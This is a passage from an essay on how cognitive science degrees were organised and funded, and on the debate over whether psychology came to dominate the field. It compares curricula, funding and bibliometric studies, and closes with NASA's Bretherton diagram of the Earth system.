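Workshop participants found the programmes very similar but thought their core content still varied too much. They hoped that informal meetings would eventually lead to formal recommendations from the Cognitive Science Society. Until then, a university could design a programme to suit its own departments and call it cognitive science. The participants gave teaching materials the highest priority for new funding. The two organisers, both from Hampshire, had reason to favour this because they had co-written one of the field's textbooks.

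### What San Diego and Vassar taught instead

Stillings describes four established curricula in detail. The clearest contrast is between UCSD, which had a department with its own courses, and Vassar, which borrowed its staff from five departments.

| | UC San Diego | Vassar College |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Department of cognitive science | Programme with staff from psychology, computer science, anthropology (linguistics), philosophy and biology |
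| Core | Ten quarter-length courses, in sequences on cognitive phenomena, cognitive neuroscience and modelling | Five courses: an introduction, perception and action, knowledge and cognition, methods, and an advanced seminar |
| Other required courses | Three quarters of calculus, logic and statistics, programming, and the neurobiology of cognition | Statistics and experimental design |
| Specialisation | Three electives, or six for the Bachelor of Science | One of four tracks, each with seven courses from the cooperating departments |
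| Thesis | For honours students | For everyone |

At San Diego, the sequence on cognitive phenomena covered material that other universities would spread over courses in cognitive psychology, child development, syntax, semantics, and cognition and culture. Students studied ideas from linguistics and anthropology without having to take a course in either department. In the modelling sequence, they wrote programs that manipulated symbols and programs that simulated neural networks.

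The San Diego sequences roughly match the three axes (ability, technique and level of organisation) that Bermúdez proposed to replace the hexagon, so a department with enough staff could evidently organise its teaching around them.

Vassar did something similar on a smaller scale. Its course on perception and action included practical work with robots, and students in its methods course studied one research problem closely each term. Students took more than half of their courses in the cooperating departments. The four tracks for these courses were formal models, cross-species studies, language, and learning and development, each of which spans more than one discipline. The five departments did not include linguistics, which entered the programme through anthropology.

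The other two examples also departed from the usual rule. Brown University required courses in cognitive psychology, language, perception and cognitive neuroscience. At Hampshire, which had neither grades nor credit hours, each student negotiated a course of study and a year-long thesis with two members of staff.

All four had received strong support from their institutions and from government or private foundations. They moved away from one course per discipline when they could afford to, which suggests that cost was a bigger reason for the rule than belief in the map. However, Stillings was arguing for integrated courses and chose his examples partly to show that they could work.

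Designing such courses could be expensive. In 1996 Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that supported higher education among other causes, awarded $1,475,000 to develop an undergraduate minor on cognitive science in the workplace. The grant ran for nine years and one month.

### How programmes got their professors

A programme usually began with a few enthusiasts in different departments. Before they could teach together, their departments had to agree to give them new duties, share them through joint appointments, or let them leave for a new department. According to Stillings, a department might refuse for fear that a new programme would compete with it for students, operating funds, space and future posts.

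The enthusiasts also took a risk, and some began to fear that working on the programme would harm their chances of tenure (a permanent post) or promotion. Stillings does not explain how, but the likely reason is that a professor's home department has a large say in the decision and may give little credit for a course taught to another programme's students or an article outside its own discipline. A joint appointment formally recognises both sets of duties but can leave the professor with two groups of colleagues to satisfy.

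Even after approval, programmes without departmental status often had to renegotiate teaching commitments and budgets, and they struggled to get new appointments. If the only linguist in such a programme retired, the linguistics department might prefer a replacement with no interest in cognition.

A department of cognitive science could make its own appointments. UCSD decided to create one in 1986 and describes it as the first in the world. Brown and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also had departments by the time of the workshop, but most programmes remained arrangements between departments. Universities often received outside money for research and graduate training before they created an undergraduate degree. Colleges had to propose the undergraduate degree directly, without a successful graduate programme to cite.

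San Diego also kept the interdisciplinary doctorate it had created before the department. Members of twelve departments take part, representing all six of the hexagon's disciplines and others, such as music and psychiatry, that the Sloan committee had not included. People whose work fitted none of the older departments gained the most from such arrangements. Hutchins, who has never held a post in a traditional discipline, says that cognitive science became "a home and something of a refuge" for him.

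Much later, San Diego received the solid basis that McCarthy had recommended, when Robert Glushko, who earned his doctorate there in 1979, and Pamela Samuelson gave $4 million for four endowed chairs. The head of the department said it was the largest gift of its kind in the department's nearly 40 years. None of the chairs is reserved for a particular discipline. One is for research on how people and systems find meaningful structure in complex environments, another is for design cognition, and two are for the foundations and underlying processes of human thought.

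### New research and full timetables

Teachers in 1993 also had to make room for three lines of research that had emerged since the first programmes opened. The early curricula had shared a common theory, the symbolic account of thought that connectionists challenged in the 1980s and that Stillings calls the classical view. On this view, the mind transforms structured expressions much as a logician derives one formula from another, and researchers could study this process with little regard for the brain or its surroundings.

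Artificial neural networks do without the symbolic expressions of the classical view. They consist of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Understanding how they learn requires calculus and linear algebra, whereas the classical view had called for logic and the theory of computation. Programmes that already had too many methods courses now needed to teach this different mathematics.

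Cognitive neuroscientists studied how the brain carries out the processes that psychologists had described, so Stillings expected more programmes to require a laboratory course in neuroscience. Researchers in the third development, situated action, emphasised that people think with the help of their physical and social surroundings. Hutchins, for example, studied how a crew and its instruments together navigate a large ship. No one aboard does the whole computation, so a model of one mind will miss part of it.

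Each of these developments cast doubt on something the existing courses taught as a foundation, so adding an extra lecture was not enough. Teachers had to discard some material and rethink the rest, and most had finished their own training before the new work began. If a degree was assembled from other departments' courses, the people running it might not control the syllabus that needed changing.

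The disciplinary headings were little help. Neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and electrical engineers attended the small meeting at UCSD in June 1979 that Abrahamsen and Bechtel consider the turning point for neural networks, but mathematics and electrical engineering are not on the hexagon. Situated action would have given anthropologists a reason to teach in these programmes, but anthropology was the discipline that the usual required courses left out.

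The Sloan programme helped create this difficulty. Hinton and Anderson, who organised the 1979 meeting, had belonged to the same postdoctoral programme as Hutchins. Bringing young people from different disciplines together for a few years, as McCarthy had advised, helped produce research that was then hard to fit into the new degrees.

### Two foundations pay for a single link

In 1989 two other foundations, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, put a similar amount of money into one connection between the hexagon's disciplines. They wanted to bring neurobiologists and cognitive scientists together, and Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* described the aim as getting "a new discipline off the ground". Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* reported funding of $12 million for the first three years. A main purpose was to support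 outstanding postdoctoral work that might not find money elsewhere.

That comes to $4 million a year, compared with $2–3 million a year for the Sloan programme if it spent the full $15 million. US prices rose by about half between 1980 and 1989, so the two programmes probably spent at a similar rate in real terms. But the Sloan programme covered a field with six contributing disciplines, while the McDonnell-Pew programme funded the area where two of them met.

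Pennisi reported that six institutions would receive $1.2 million each, but there were eventually eight awards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. One went jointly to UCSD, the Salk Institute and the Scripps Clinic for a centre to study perception, language and memory, with support for eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows. The newspaper reported a three-year grant, while the James S. McDonnell Foundation's record, *Support of a Center grant in the McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience*, lists four years. The centre's director, Terrence Sejnowski, had worked on neural networks with Rumelhart and Hinton in the early 1980s.

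The Sloan Foundation had paid universities to encourage contact across the whole field and let them decide which connections mattered. McDonnell and Pew instead chose the connection themselves and gave it a name, centres, students and postdoctoral posts. Young researchers could now make a career in cognitive neuroscience without calling themselves cognitive scientists. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, most cognitive scientists at first saw the new field as a distraction or a competitor, though by the twenty-first century the two increasingly overlapped.

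Pennisi's list of applicants allows a rough comparison between applicants that won centre grants and those that did not. Brown, Harvard, Iowa, Pittsburgh and Yale applied but do not appear among the winners. Yet by 1993 Brown required every cognitive science student to take a course in cognitive neuroscience. San Diego, a winner, taught a year-long sequence on the subject. Two universities are too few to show how much the grants mattered, especially as both already had departments, but Brown's case shows that the subject could enter a degree without a centre grant. The grants may have made more difference to research training than to undergraduate courses.

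### Half a post and fourteen courses

Many of the problems that Stillings described remained in May 2025, when four speakers discussed cognitive science degrees at an online roundtable, the first event in the Cognitive Science Society's *Higher Education Webinar Series* (2025). Goldrick, of Northwestern University, described one programme without a department, which had the equivalent of half a post dedicated to cognitive science. Its students had to take 14 courses, two of them specifically for cognitive science students, and could choose from about two more. He called this a fact of life for such programmes.

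Edinburgh's cognitive science degree admits about 20 students a year and depends on the goodwill of four departments (philosophy, psychology, linguistics and informatics), according to *Cognitive Science in Edinburgh* (Rohde, 2025). Rohde, a linguist who directs the degree, told the roundtable that students have great freedom but no home department, and risk "slipping between the cracks". A philosopher, a psychologist and a linguist teach the first-year introduction together. Rohde was still asking whether to add a final-year course for everyone, what it would cover, and whether students might do better with the freedom to go deeper.

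Edinburgh had been bringing the disciplines together since the 1960s, so a long history does not by itself produce a department. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education*, Lombrozo (2025) pointed out that few universities have a cognitive science department, and that even those that do often rely on related departments for many of their courses. Lombrozo, who directs Princeton's programme from a post in psychology, also saw value in letting students take different routes through such a broad field, whereas the 1993 workshop had wanted to limit this variety.

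The Society held a second roundtable in June 2025 for people thinking of starting a programme or centre, and set up a mailing list for those who run them. Goldrick's own proposals were modest enough that a programme with half a post could adopt them. He wanted introductory courses to give students practice moving between disciplines, and advanced courses to make them combine what they had learned. In one Northwestern course, students who respond to a visiting speaker must connect the talk explicitly to their reading and other courses.

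## Whether cognitive science became the field on the map

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed to integrate, and Goldrick drew on that conclusion. *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the second journal of the Cognitive Science Society, printed eleven commentaries on their 2019 study, and they replied in 2020. Hardly anyone in the exchange denied that psychologists had come to dominate the field, but the participants disagreed about whether this was a failure. The answer depends a good deal on how literally one takes the hexagon.

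### Four measures

Most earlier studies had counted publications. Núñez and colleagues added two measures of teaching, because a young field might still be multidisciplinary in print while it trained people who would later integrate it, as Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*

| Indicator | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Author affiliations | All 1,020 articles in the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology more than half, computer science 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3%, anthropology 1%; under 10% from departments or programmes of cognitive science |
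| Journal citations | Journals that cited *Cognitive Science* or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Mostly psychology, little neuroscience, no anthropology or philosophy; 23% fewer journals by the end |
| Faculty doctorates | The only four departments of cognitive science that award doctorates | Psychology over-represented, no anthropologists, large differences between departments |
| Undergraduate curricula | All 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in the field in 2018 | No discipline in the core requirements of more than 80% of institutions; anthropology in none |

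Two later writers repeat these figures but disagree about what they mean. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, largely accepts them and regrets what they show. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, thinks the two publication measures reveal nothing about the state of the field, since a psychologist can do cognitive science without changing departments.

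The curriculum data bear most directly on training. Núñez and colleagues counted a course as explicitly cognitive science if it had a cognitive science code or used the words in its title. Only eight institutions (24%) required students to take more than half of their coursework in such courses. Eighteen (55%) required a quarter or less, and seven (21%) required none. The measure depends on labels, so a course on language and the mind that a linguist and a psychologist taught together would not count if the linguistics department listed it under its own code. Rigoli and colleagues add that no course title was common to all the programmes. Twenty-five years after the 1993 workshop, there was still no agreed core of the kind its participants had hoped for.

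Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had essentially absorbed the field. They interpreted this using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members protect while they revise the theories around it. They took the core of cognitive science to be the idea that the mind computes with representations. In their view, researchers in the other disciplines had gradually lost interest in studying the mind on those terms, rather than being pushed out by psychologists.

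The word "cognitive" no longer united the disciplines either. Psychologists usually use it to mean the information-processing approach, so recent textbooks of cognitive psychology leave out Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, although both studied thought and language. In linguistics, it names a school that arose in the 1980s in opposition to Chomsky, whose work had earned linguistics its place among the founding disciplines.

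### Three decades of references

Citation studies had pointed the same way for years. Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006), in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, warned that psychologists might already dominate both the field and its journal, which Goldstone had edited. They also found that the journal's articles in 2004 drew mainly on psychology and neighbouring disciplines, but that a much wider range of researchers cited them, including many in computing. A study of the articles' references alone would miss this wider audience.

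Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, extended the analysis to 904 documents that *Cognitive Science* published from 1980 to 2011. They recorded which journals each document cited and used factor analysis to group journals that tend to appear in the same reference lists. The method gives each journal a "loading" on each group, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the journal follows the group's citation pattern.

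Leydesdorff and Goldstone distinguished three periods. In the late 1980s, *Cognitive Science* had negative loadings on both experimental psychology and formal linguistics, which suggests that its contributors were building a literature apart from their parent disciplines. In the late 1990s, it had positive loadings on four of the five groups, all except biology. By 2005–2008, which they called a period of reintegration, its highest loading was on cognitive psychology.

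That is a strong word for a loading of 0.21, especially since the journal also had a loading of 0.12 on a mixed group of psychology, AI and language journals. Together, the five groups accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in citations. A separate map for 2011 gives firmer support. It places *Cognitive Science* among psychology journals. *Artificial Intelligence* began by covering much the same subjects, but the only neighbour the two journals share on the map is the general weekly *Science*.

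Cognitive science might have developed as AI did. Between 1986 and 1988 the main AI journals began to cite one another as a distinct group, and AI became a specialty with its own departments, curricula and conferences, losing much of its interdisciplinarity in the process. Cognitive scientists never had a cluster of journals independent of psychology. But Leydesdorff and Goldstone also suggest that psychology had itself become more open to neuroscience and other outside influences, and that the journal's mission had therefore partly succeeded inside the discipline that absorbed it.

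### What the founders wanted

Critics who say cognitive science failed assume that its founders aimed at a unified science, which Gentner disputes. In August 2019 she asked two founders of the journal and the Society about this. Donald Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition, and added that no discipline has one. Allan Collins doubted that any of the founders had thought about the matter. Cooper (2019) likewise argues in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science* that many early researchers never intended to create a coherent interdisciplinary field.

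Both men were recalling events forty years later, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with her question. The journal's early editorials are better evidence, but they are mixed. In 1977 Collins described the new journal as "another trapping in the formation of a new discipline". In 1980 he called cognitive science multidisciplinary, but hoped that "a substantive science of cognition" would emerge. The journal's subtitle has always been *A Multidisciplinary Journal*.

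Gardner's history described two ambitions for cognitive science, a weak version that was multidisciplinary and a strong one that was interdisciplinary. Núñez and colleagues used this distinction in their 2020 response, *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, to argue again that the field began with cooperation and never moved on to the strong version. They pointed again to the imbalance between disciplines, the lack of a shared conceptual core and the inconsistent curricula. Gentner agrees that no unified theory has appeared, so her objection does not undermine their description of the field. But the field failed only by the standards of those founders who wanted the strong version, and evidently not all of them did.

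Other commentators rejected the standard itself. French (2019), in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, accepts the account of what became of the original plan but thinks the field is doing well on a different path. He defines it as researchers from different fields talking to one another about how cognition arises, with no fixed list of disciplines. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, sees the field as united by questions about what minds are, where they come from and how they work.

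McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, object that the criteria misrepresent the field, which they say is thriving in research and education. Student numbers partly support this. Data USA, a website of public statistics, lists 3,121 cognitive science degrees for 2024, up about 5%. But a popular degree can consist largely of other departments' courses, so growth is not evidence against the complaint about integration.

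There was much more agreement about the imbalance between disciplines. Gentner thinks that pluralism is harmless but that dominance by one discipline threatens the field's future. Goel (2019), in *A Cognitive Reformation*, also accepts that cognitive psychology dominates, and proposes reforms because he thinks contact between disciplines produces new ideas, models and methods.

### Trees and specialised departments

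Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects to the method used in the citation analysis. Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, in which a program joins the journals with the most similar citation patterns, then joins the resulting groups until all the journals are on a single tree. Each journal ends up on one branch, so a journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics can't be placed between them. Psychologists also write most of the articles in *Cognitive Science* and cite the literature they know, so the program will tend to put the journal on the psychology branch.

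Schunn also noticed a trend in the study's trees that its authors had not stressed. Between 2000 and 2014, *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and, once it existed, *Topics in Cognitive Science* formed an increasingly tight group that grew more distant from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. This trend is hard to reconcile with absorption. However, the objection weakens only the citation measure, because the other three measures do not rely on clustering.

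Schunn's second argument is that the differences between departments are a sensible response to limits on what any group of people can learn, rather than a sign of immaturity, as Núñez and colleagues had treated them. A small department cannot cover six disciplines in depth, so Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leans towards psychology, Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and Central European University towards neuroscience. Each can offer students something the others lack, and if funding for neuroscience collapsed, only some departments would suffer.

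He also denies that a settled curriculum is a fair test of whether a field is a discipline, because psychology would hardly pass it either. Introductory physics consists mostly of material more than a century old, while psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, which they have studied since the nineteenth century.

Specialisation explains well why departments differ, but it explains less convincingly what they have in common. If universities were simply choosing different strengths, a few should have chosen anthropology. Four doctoral departments are too few to test this well, but none of the 33 undergraduate programmes required an anthropology course.

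### From a quarter to the whole

Estimates of psychology's share of cognitive science vary widely. *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?*, a study of publications in the Web of Science database, gives one of the lowest. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, counted first authors over the decade to 2022. Cooper analysed the submission form for *Cognitive Science*, on which people tick any of nine fields that apply. Coltheart read all 131 articles in the journal's 2021 volume.

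| Source | What was counted | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?* | Publications by subject category | About 27% |
| Gentner | Authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade | About 25% in 1978, over 50% in 2008 |
| Núñez and colleagues | Affiliations of authors in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Over 50% |
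| Abburu and Mukherjee | First authors' departments, 2012–2022 | 57% in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, 50% at the Society's conference |
| Cooper | Submissions to *Cognitive Science* marked as psychology | 78.0% in 2002–2006, 70.7% in 2015–2019 |
| Coltheart | Articles of 2021 that use findings from cognitive psychology | 100% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between where people work and what they write about. A linguist who runs experiments belongs to one department but can tick two fields, so Cooper's percentages add up to more than 100 and his figure for psychology is higher than psychology's share of affiliations.

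In his data, linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2% of submissions, although Gentner, who reports the figures, notes that much of the gain was in psycholinguistics. Computer science and AI fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. Philosophy and anthropology, already low, fell further. Psychology's dominance may therefore have passed its peak, but the share from computer science and AI, which had contributed more of the journal's first volume than any other discipline, was falling much faster.

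It is unclear whether psychology's decline continued, because the trend depends on how one treats submissions with no field ticked. Cooper supplied Coltheart with figures for 2020 and 2021, in which psychology accounts for 47.6% and 45.6% of all ticks. Converted into a share of submissions, these come to about 68% and 62%, a further fall. But about one submission in seven had no field ticked. Excluding those, the shares are about 80% and 73%, which is no clear fall from the earlier years.

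Coltheart's 100% results partly from his definition. He argues that research counts as cognitive science only if it involves cognitive psychology and another discipline, and then finds cognitive psychology in every article. He describes two of the articles as purely linguistics and one as purely AI, yet counts all three as drawing on cognitive psychology. His count of single-discipline articles is more informative. By his judgement, 54 of the 131 articles (41%) drew on only one discipline, which is close to the 44% of submissions whose authors ticked only one field. Two quite different methods thus suggest that about two-fifths of the work in a journal that calls itself multidisciplinary belongs to a single discipline.

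Unlike the other studies, Abburu and Mukherjee's includes a comparison with psychology's own journals. Psychology departments provided 59% of first authors in the flagship journal *Psychological Science*, almost the same as the 57% in the two cognitive science journals. The most frequent keywords were also nearly identical, except that computational modelling and language acquisition were more prominent in cognitive science. These results support the title of their paper, but they also show that affiliation is a blunt measure of interdisciplinarity, because *Psychological Science* is not usually called interdisciplinary even though two-fifths of its first authors come from outside psychology departments.

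Studies that look beyond one or two journals find a different mix. Cheng, Foster and Lee (2022), in *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields*, used a program to sort the abstracts of 59,384 cognitive science papers into 50 topics by the words they contained. Cognitive psychology was prominent, and topics from anthropology and philosophy were rare, but neuroscience and AI also played a large part, especially after 2012. Their near-absence from the 2019 study therefore partly reflects that study's reliance on one journal. Núñez and colleagues had observed that neuroscientists generally choose to publish elsewhere.

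Alaşehir and Acartürk (2022) compared the wording of publications in cognitive science and related fields using Doc2Vec, a program that represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar wording get similar lists. Abburu and Mukherjee cite this study as evidence that interdisciplinarity has grown. Interdisciplinarity can grow even while psychologists remain the majority. When a psychologist writes about syntax, the article raises psychology's share in a count of affiliations, but its vocabulary may bring the journal closer to linguistics. Text similarity is also an imperfect measure, because authors can share a vocabulary without sharing a method. In *Cross-Disciplinarity in Cognitive Science*, a doctoral thesis that continues this work, Alaşehir (2024) argues that measuring the mixture of disciplines takes several kinds of analysis.

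### Why psychologists came to predominate

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that there are more psychologists. The American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, according to Bender, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. Among authors in *Cognitive Science*, the ratio was more than 50 to 1. The membership figures understate the gap in the number of cognitive researchers, because cognitive psychology is a large branch of psychology, while cognitive anthropology has always been a marginal branch of anthropology. Size might therefore account for most of the difference between these two disciplines.

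It cannot account for computer science, which has grown enormously since 2002 while its share of submissions to the journal has fallen by more than half.

Núñez and colleagues preferred to explain the imbalance by the field's commitment to computation, which suited cognitive psychologists best. They quoted the announcement of the Society's 2017 conference, which proposed computation as the foundational theory of how people process information, and remarked that this leaves little room for anthropologists or for biologists who study living systems in the real world. The explanation works well for those groups, but it doesn't explain why computer scientists left, since they should have been the least likely to be driven away by a computational definition.

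The two conditions in the 1978 definition may together explain more than either does alone. The definition required an interest in computation, which put off many anthropologists. It also confined the subject to the mind and brain, which excluded much of AI, as McCarthy complained. Collins made this second condition explicit in the journal's first issue, warning that the editors would be biased against descriptions of intelligent systems, however excellent, that offered no insight into human processing. Psychologists who build models of mental processes easily meet both conditions.

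The definition stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain why the shares changed. In AI, the work itself probably changed. Gentner points out that many AI researchers now have industrial jobs that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. They have also had their own journals, departments and conferences since the late 1980s.

The way journals and universities judge work may have added to the imbalance. Gentner wants reviewers to stop insisting that every paper include experiments with human subjects, a demand that suits psychologists and deters people who build simulations or analyse collections of texts. She adds that people recognise excellent work more easily in their own area, so a field that is in the majority tends to stay there. Leydesdorff and Goldstone mention university rankings, which in the 2000s encouraged evaluation by discipline and made interdisciplinary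 publishing riskier. These explanations are plausible but haven't been tested directly. Cooper's figures count submissions, so reviewers could have contributed to those trends only by discouraging people from submitting.

### Anthropology's corner

Anthropology had an equal corner on the hexagon, but by 2019 it had no required courses, and none of the four doctoral departments employed anyone trained in it. Hutchins had shown that an anthropologist could make a career in cognitive science, but universities were not obliged to hire another.

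Bender, who has worked to bring anthropologists back into the field, looked for their work in the Society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes groups of articles on a chosen theme. She searched the titles and keywords of 442 contributions from 2009 to 2018 for terms such as "ethno", "folk" and "cultur". She found 37 contributions that explicitly concerned anthropology or archaeology and another 18 that dealt with culture or used anthropological methods, together 12% of the total. Anthropological work appeared in 13 of the 42 themes.

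This figure is much better than the 1% for affiliations, but it measures something different. Bender counted subjects and methods, so an article by a psychologist about culture could qualify. The journal's editors also have instructions to recruit work from outside the mainstream. The theme with the most contributions was the role of anthropology in cognitive science, so some of the articles in her count are about the discipline's uncertain place in the field. She concedes that none of her qualifications substantially changes the overall imbalance.

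She argues more convincingly that citation studies undercount anthropologists, who often publish in books and interdisciplinary journals. One article she considers a model of collaboration, a study in Madagascar of how people understand death, cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two appeared in anthropology journals. Even if *Cognitive Science* published many more such articles, its count of citations to anthropology journals would barely rise.

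Ideas can also stop being associated with the discipline they came from as they spread. Bender traces distributed cognition, the idea behind Hutchins's study of ship navigation, to anthropology. Once psychologists adopt such an idea, it looks like ordinary cognitive science. On this view, a discipline may have influenced the field's content a good deal without gaining any of its jobs. One would expect the same from Gieryn's account of phrenology.

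A university can list a discipline as related to cognitive science without requiring a course in it. Carleton College lists anthropology among the fields related to its cognitive science major, along with robotics and behavioural economics, while its core requirements include courses in syntax and in data analysis for psychologists. Anthropology has no required course of its own, probably because there were too few interested professors to bargain for one.

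The hexagon has no corner for education, yet education accounted for 4.0% of the fields that authors ticked when they submitted to *Cognitive Science* in 2020. Anthropology, which does have a corner, accounted for 2.3%. In 2021 the figures were 5.6% and 1.5%. A place on the map was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for taking part in the field.

### The hexagon as a yardstick

Núñez and colleagues took the disciplines they looked for largely from the hexagon, so the chart in their curriculum study has a heading for anthropology even though no core curriculum contained any. If they had built the headings from the required courses alone, they would have had no reason to include anthropology, and its absence would have gone unnoticed. But the hexagon also hid some changes, because growth in areas without a corner of their own, such as education or the study of children's and animals'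 thinking, does not count as progress towards the founders' plan.

The map's equal corners are also a misleading standard. Miller ranked the disciplines and put computer science at the centre. By that ranking, the departure of the computer scientists is a more serious failure than the small number of anthropologists and philosophers, which is roughly what the founders had from the start.

The University of Basel's *Cognitive Psychology* course shows students a version of Miller's figure, asks whether it represents cognitive science well today, and refers them to the 2019 study.

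Coltheart proposes replacing the hexagon with a hub and spokes, with psychology at the centre and the other five disciplines around it. His diagram fits the field's present membership much better, and under it the dominance of psychology is no longer a problem. The same counts look like a failure under the hexagon because it presents the disciplines as equals. Choosing between the two diagrams therefore means deciding what the field ought to be, which cannot be determined from the counts.

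Some cognitive scientists have acted on the older standard. Gentner recommended that the review boards of the journal and the conference include members of all the constituent fields. In 2021 the journal's incoming editor, Rick Dale, wrote that its multidisciplinary definition might be at risk and announced additions to the editorial board: two philosophers, two anthropologists, two psychologists who were also cognitive neuroscientists, and an expert on human factors and applied cognition. Most of these appointments were in thinly represented fields on the hexagon, and Dale gave the imbalance as his reason, so this is a fairly clear case of influence through measurement. The Society also created a conference award for disciplinary diversity and integration. In 2024 Abburu and Mukherjee found that 12 of the 16 members of the Society's executive board came from psychology departments.

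## How a diagram of the Earth system shaped models, programmes and courses

In the mid-1980s, a NASA committee under Francis Bretherton, a former director of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, drew the best-known diagram of the Earth system, which scientists usually call the Bretherton diagram. Its boxes stand for parts of the planet, such as the circulation of the oceans or the chemistry of the lower atmosphere, so a university cannot use them to decide which doctorates to hire, as it can with the corners of the cognitive science hexagon. *The emergence and evolution of Earth System Science* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first systems diagram to couple the physical climate with the biogeochemical cycles, the movements of carbon, nitrogen and other elements through air, water, rock and living things.

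### A committee with satellites to justify

NASA's Advisory Council appointed the Earth System Sciences Committee in November 1983 to review the science of the Earth as a system of interacting parts, recommend a strategy for studying it and define NASA's role. The committee published a short version of its report, *Earth system science overview* (1986), and then the full report, *Earth System Science: A Closer View* (1988). The committee began with the areas where observations from space could contribute most, then added the ground measurements that would support them. It did not try to rank research priorities for all of Earth science.

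James Hansen, a climate scientist who headed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, writes in a draft chapter of his memoirs, *Battlestar Galactica* (Hansen, 2024), that NASA wanted the report because it needed scientists' support for Mission to Planet Earth. Congress was unlikely to fund the planned programme, which was built around a set of large satellites called the Earth Observing System, without that support. Bretherton at first declined to chair the committee but changed his mind after Hansen's institute invited him to speak at a seminar.

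Hansen thinks that one person has to hold a coherent summary of such a complex system in mind, and that Bretherton was that person. Bretherton often wrote the summary of a section himself and sent it to the members with his comments. The Sloan committee had assembled its report from separate summaries. This difference may explain why the NASA diagram is so much more specific about how its parts fit together.

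### Boxes that pass numbers to one another

The committee proposed to divide the study of the Earth "by timescale, rather than by discipline". Its 1988 report therefore has two diagrams. One covers thousands to millions of years, when the movements of the Earth's core, mantle and crustal plates matter most. The other, the famous one, covers decades to centuries, the period over which people can alter the planet and suffer the results.

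| Part of the diagram | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Physical climate system | Atmospheric physics and dynamics; ocean dynamics; the moisture and energy balance of the land surface |
| Biogeochemical cycles | Marine biogeochemistry; terrestrial ecosystems; chemistry of the troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) |
| Between the two | The upper atmosphere, including the ozone layer |
| Inputs from outside | The Sun, volcanoes and human activities |

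Water, as vapour, liquid and ice, connects the two main halves.

The committee told readers to think of the boxes as groups of computer subroutines, pieces of a program that each do one job. The label on each arrow names the information one box must supply to another. For example, a model of the atmosphere calculates how hard the wind pushes on the sea, how much heat crosses the surface and how far rainfall exceeds evaporation. A model of the ocean uses these figures to calculate sea surface temperature and sometimes the extent of sea ice, which the atmospheric model needs in turn. Researchers had already run promising simulations of this kind, even though the atmosphere responds within hours or days and the ocean can take centuries. In 1986 nobody had written the whole program, but a few of its modules existed and modellers were starting to link them in pairs.

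An arrow of this kind requires more agreement between researchers than a line on the hexagon does. Almost any joint project could count as the link between linguistics and psychology, whereas an oceanographer and a meteorologist who want to exchange wind data have to agree on units, places and times. They don't have to adopt each other's methods, however, and in this respect the arrows resemble the standardised forms that Grinnell gave his collectors.

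The established Earth sciences also kept a place in the diagram, since the committee expected them to supply the contents of each subroutine. It predicted that the new approach would in time create new disciplines, but it also assured specialists, whose support NASA needed, that their own fields would become more important.

### What became of the terrestrial ecosystems box

In 1986 the committee admitted that scientists knew far more about the dynamics of the atmosphere than about how large-scale land ecosystems work, and it asked for particular attention to them. It explained the difficulty in a later report. To write a subroutine, a modeller needs a set of state variables, the quantities that together describe the condition of a system at a given moment. Newtonian mechanics makes the choice almost obvious for the ocean, but nobody knew which variables would be enough for a forest or grassland.

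The committee asked particular agencies to help fill this gap. It wanted the National Science Foundation to set up observatories that would measure different types of vegetation over many years, for comparison with satellite data. It also wanted new techniques for measuring the extent and productivity of vegetation from space, ready for the Earth Observing System in the mid-1990s.

The box next appears in the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP), which the International Council for Science approved in 1986. *Evolution of natural and social science interactions in global change research programs* (Mooney, Duraiappah and Larigauderie, 2013) reports that the IGBP used a streamlined version of the Bretherton diagram as its conceptual framework. One of its early projects, Global Change and Terrestrial Ecosystems, modelled how physical and biological influences change vegetation.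 The modellers soon found they lacked figures for land use, which depends largely on people.

The diagram has an arrow for land use, running from human activities to terrestrial ecosystems. To supply the missing figures for it, the IGBP and a parallel programme of social scientists set up a joint project on land use and land cover. Its researchers compared case studies from around the world to find out what drives deforestation and the spread of cropland, and published a synthesis in 2006. The 2013 article *Land System Science* describes the field of that name, which treats the land and the decisions people make about it as one system, whereas the diagram had placed people outside the system.

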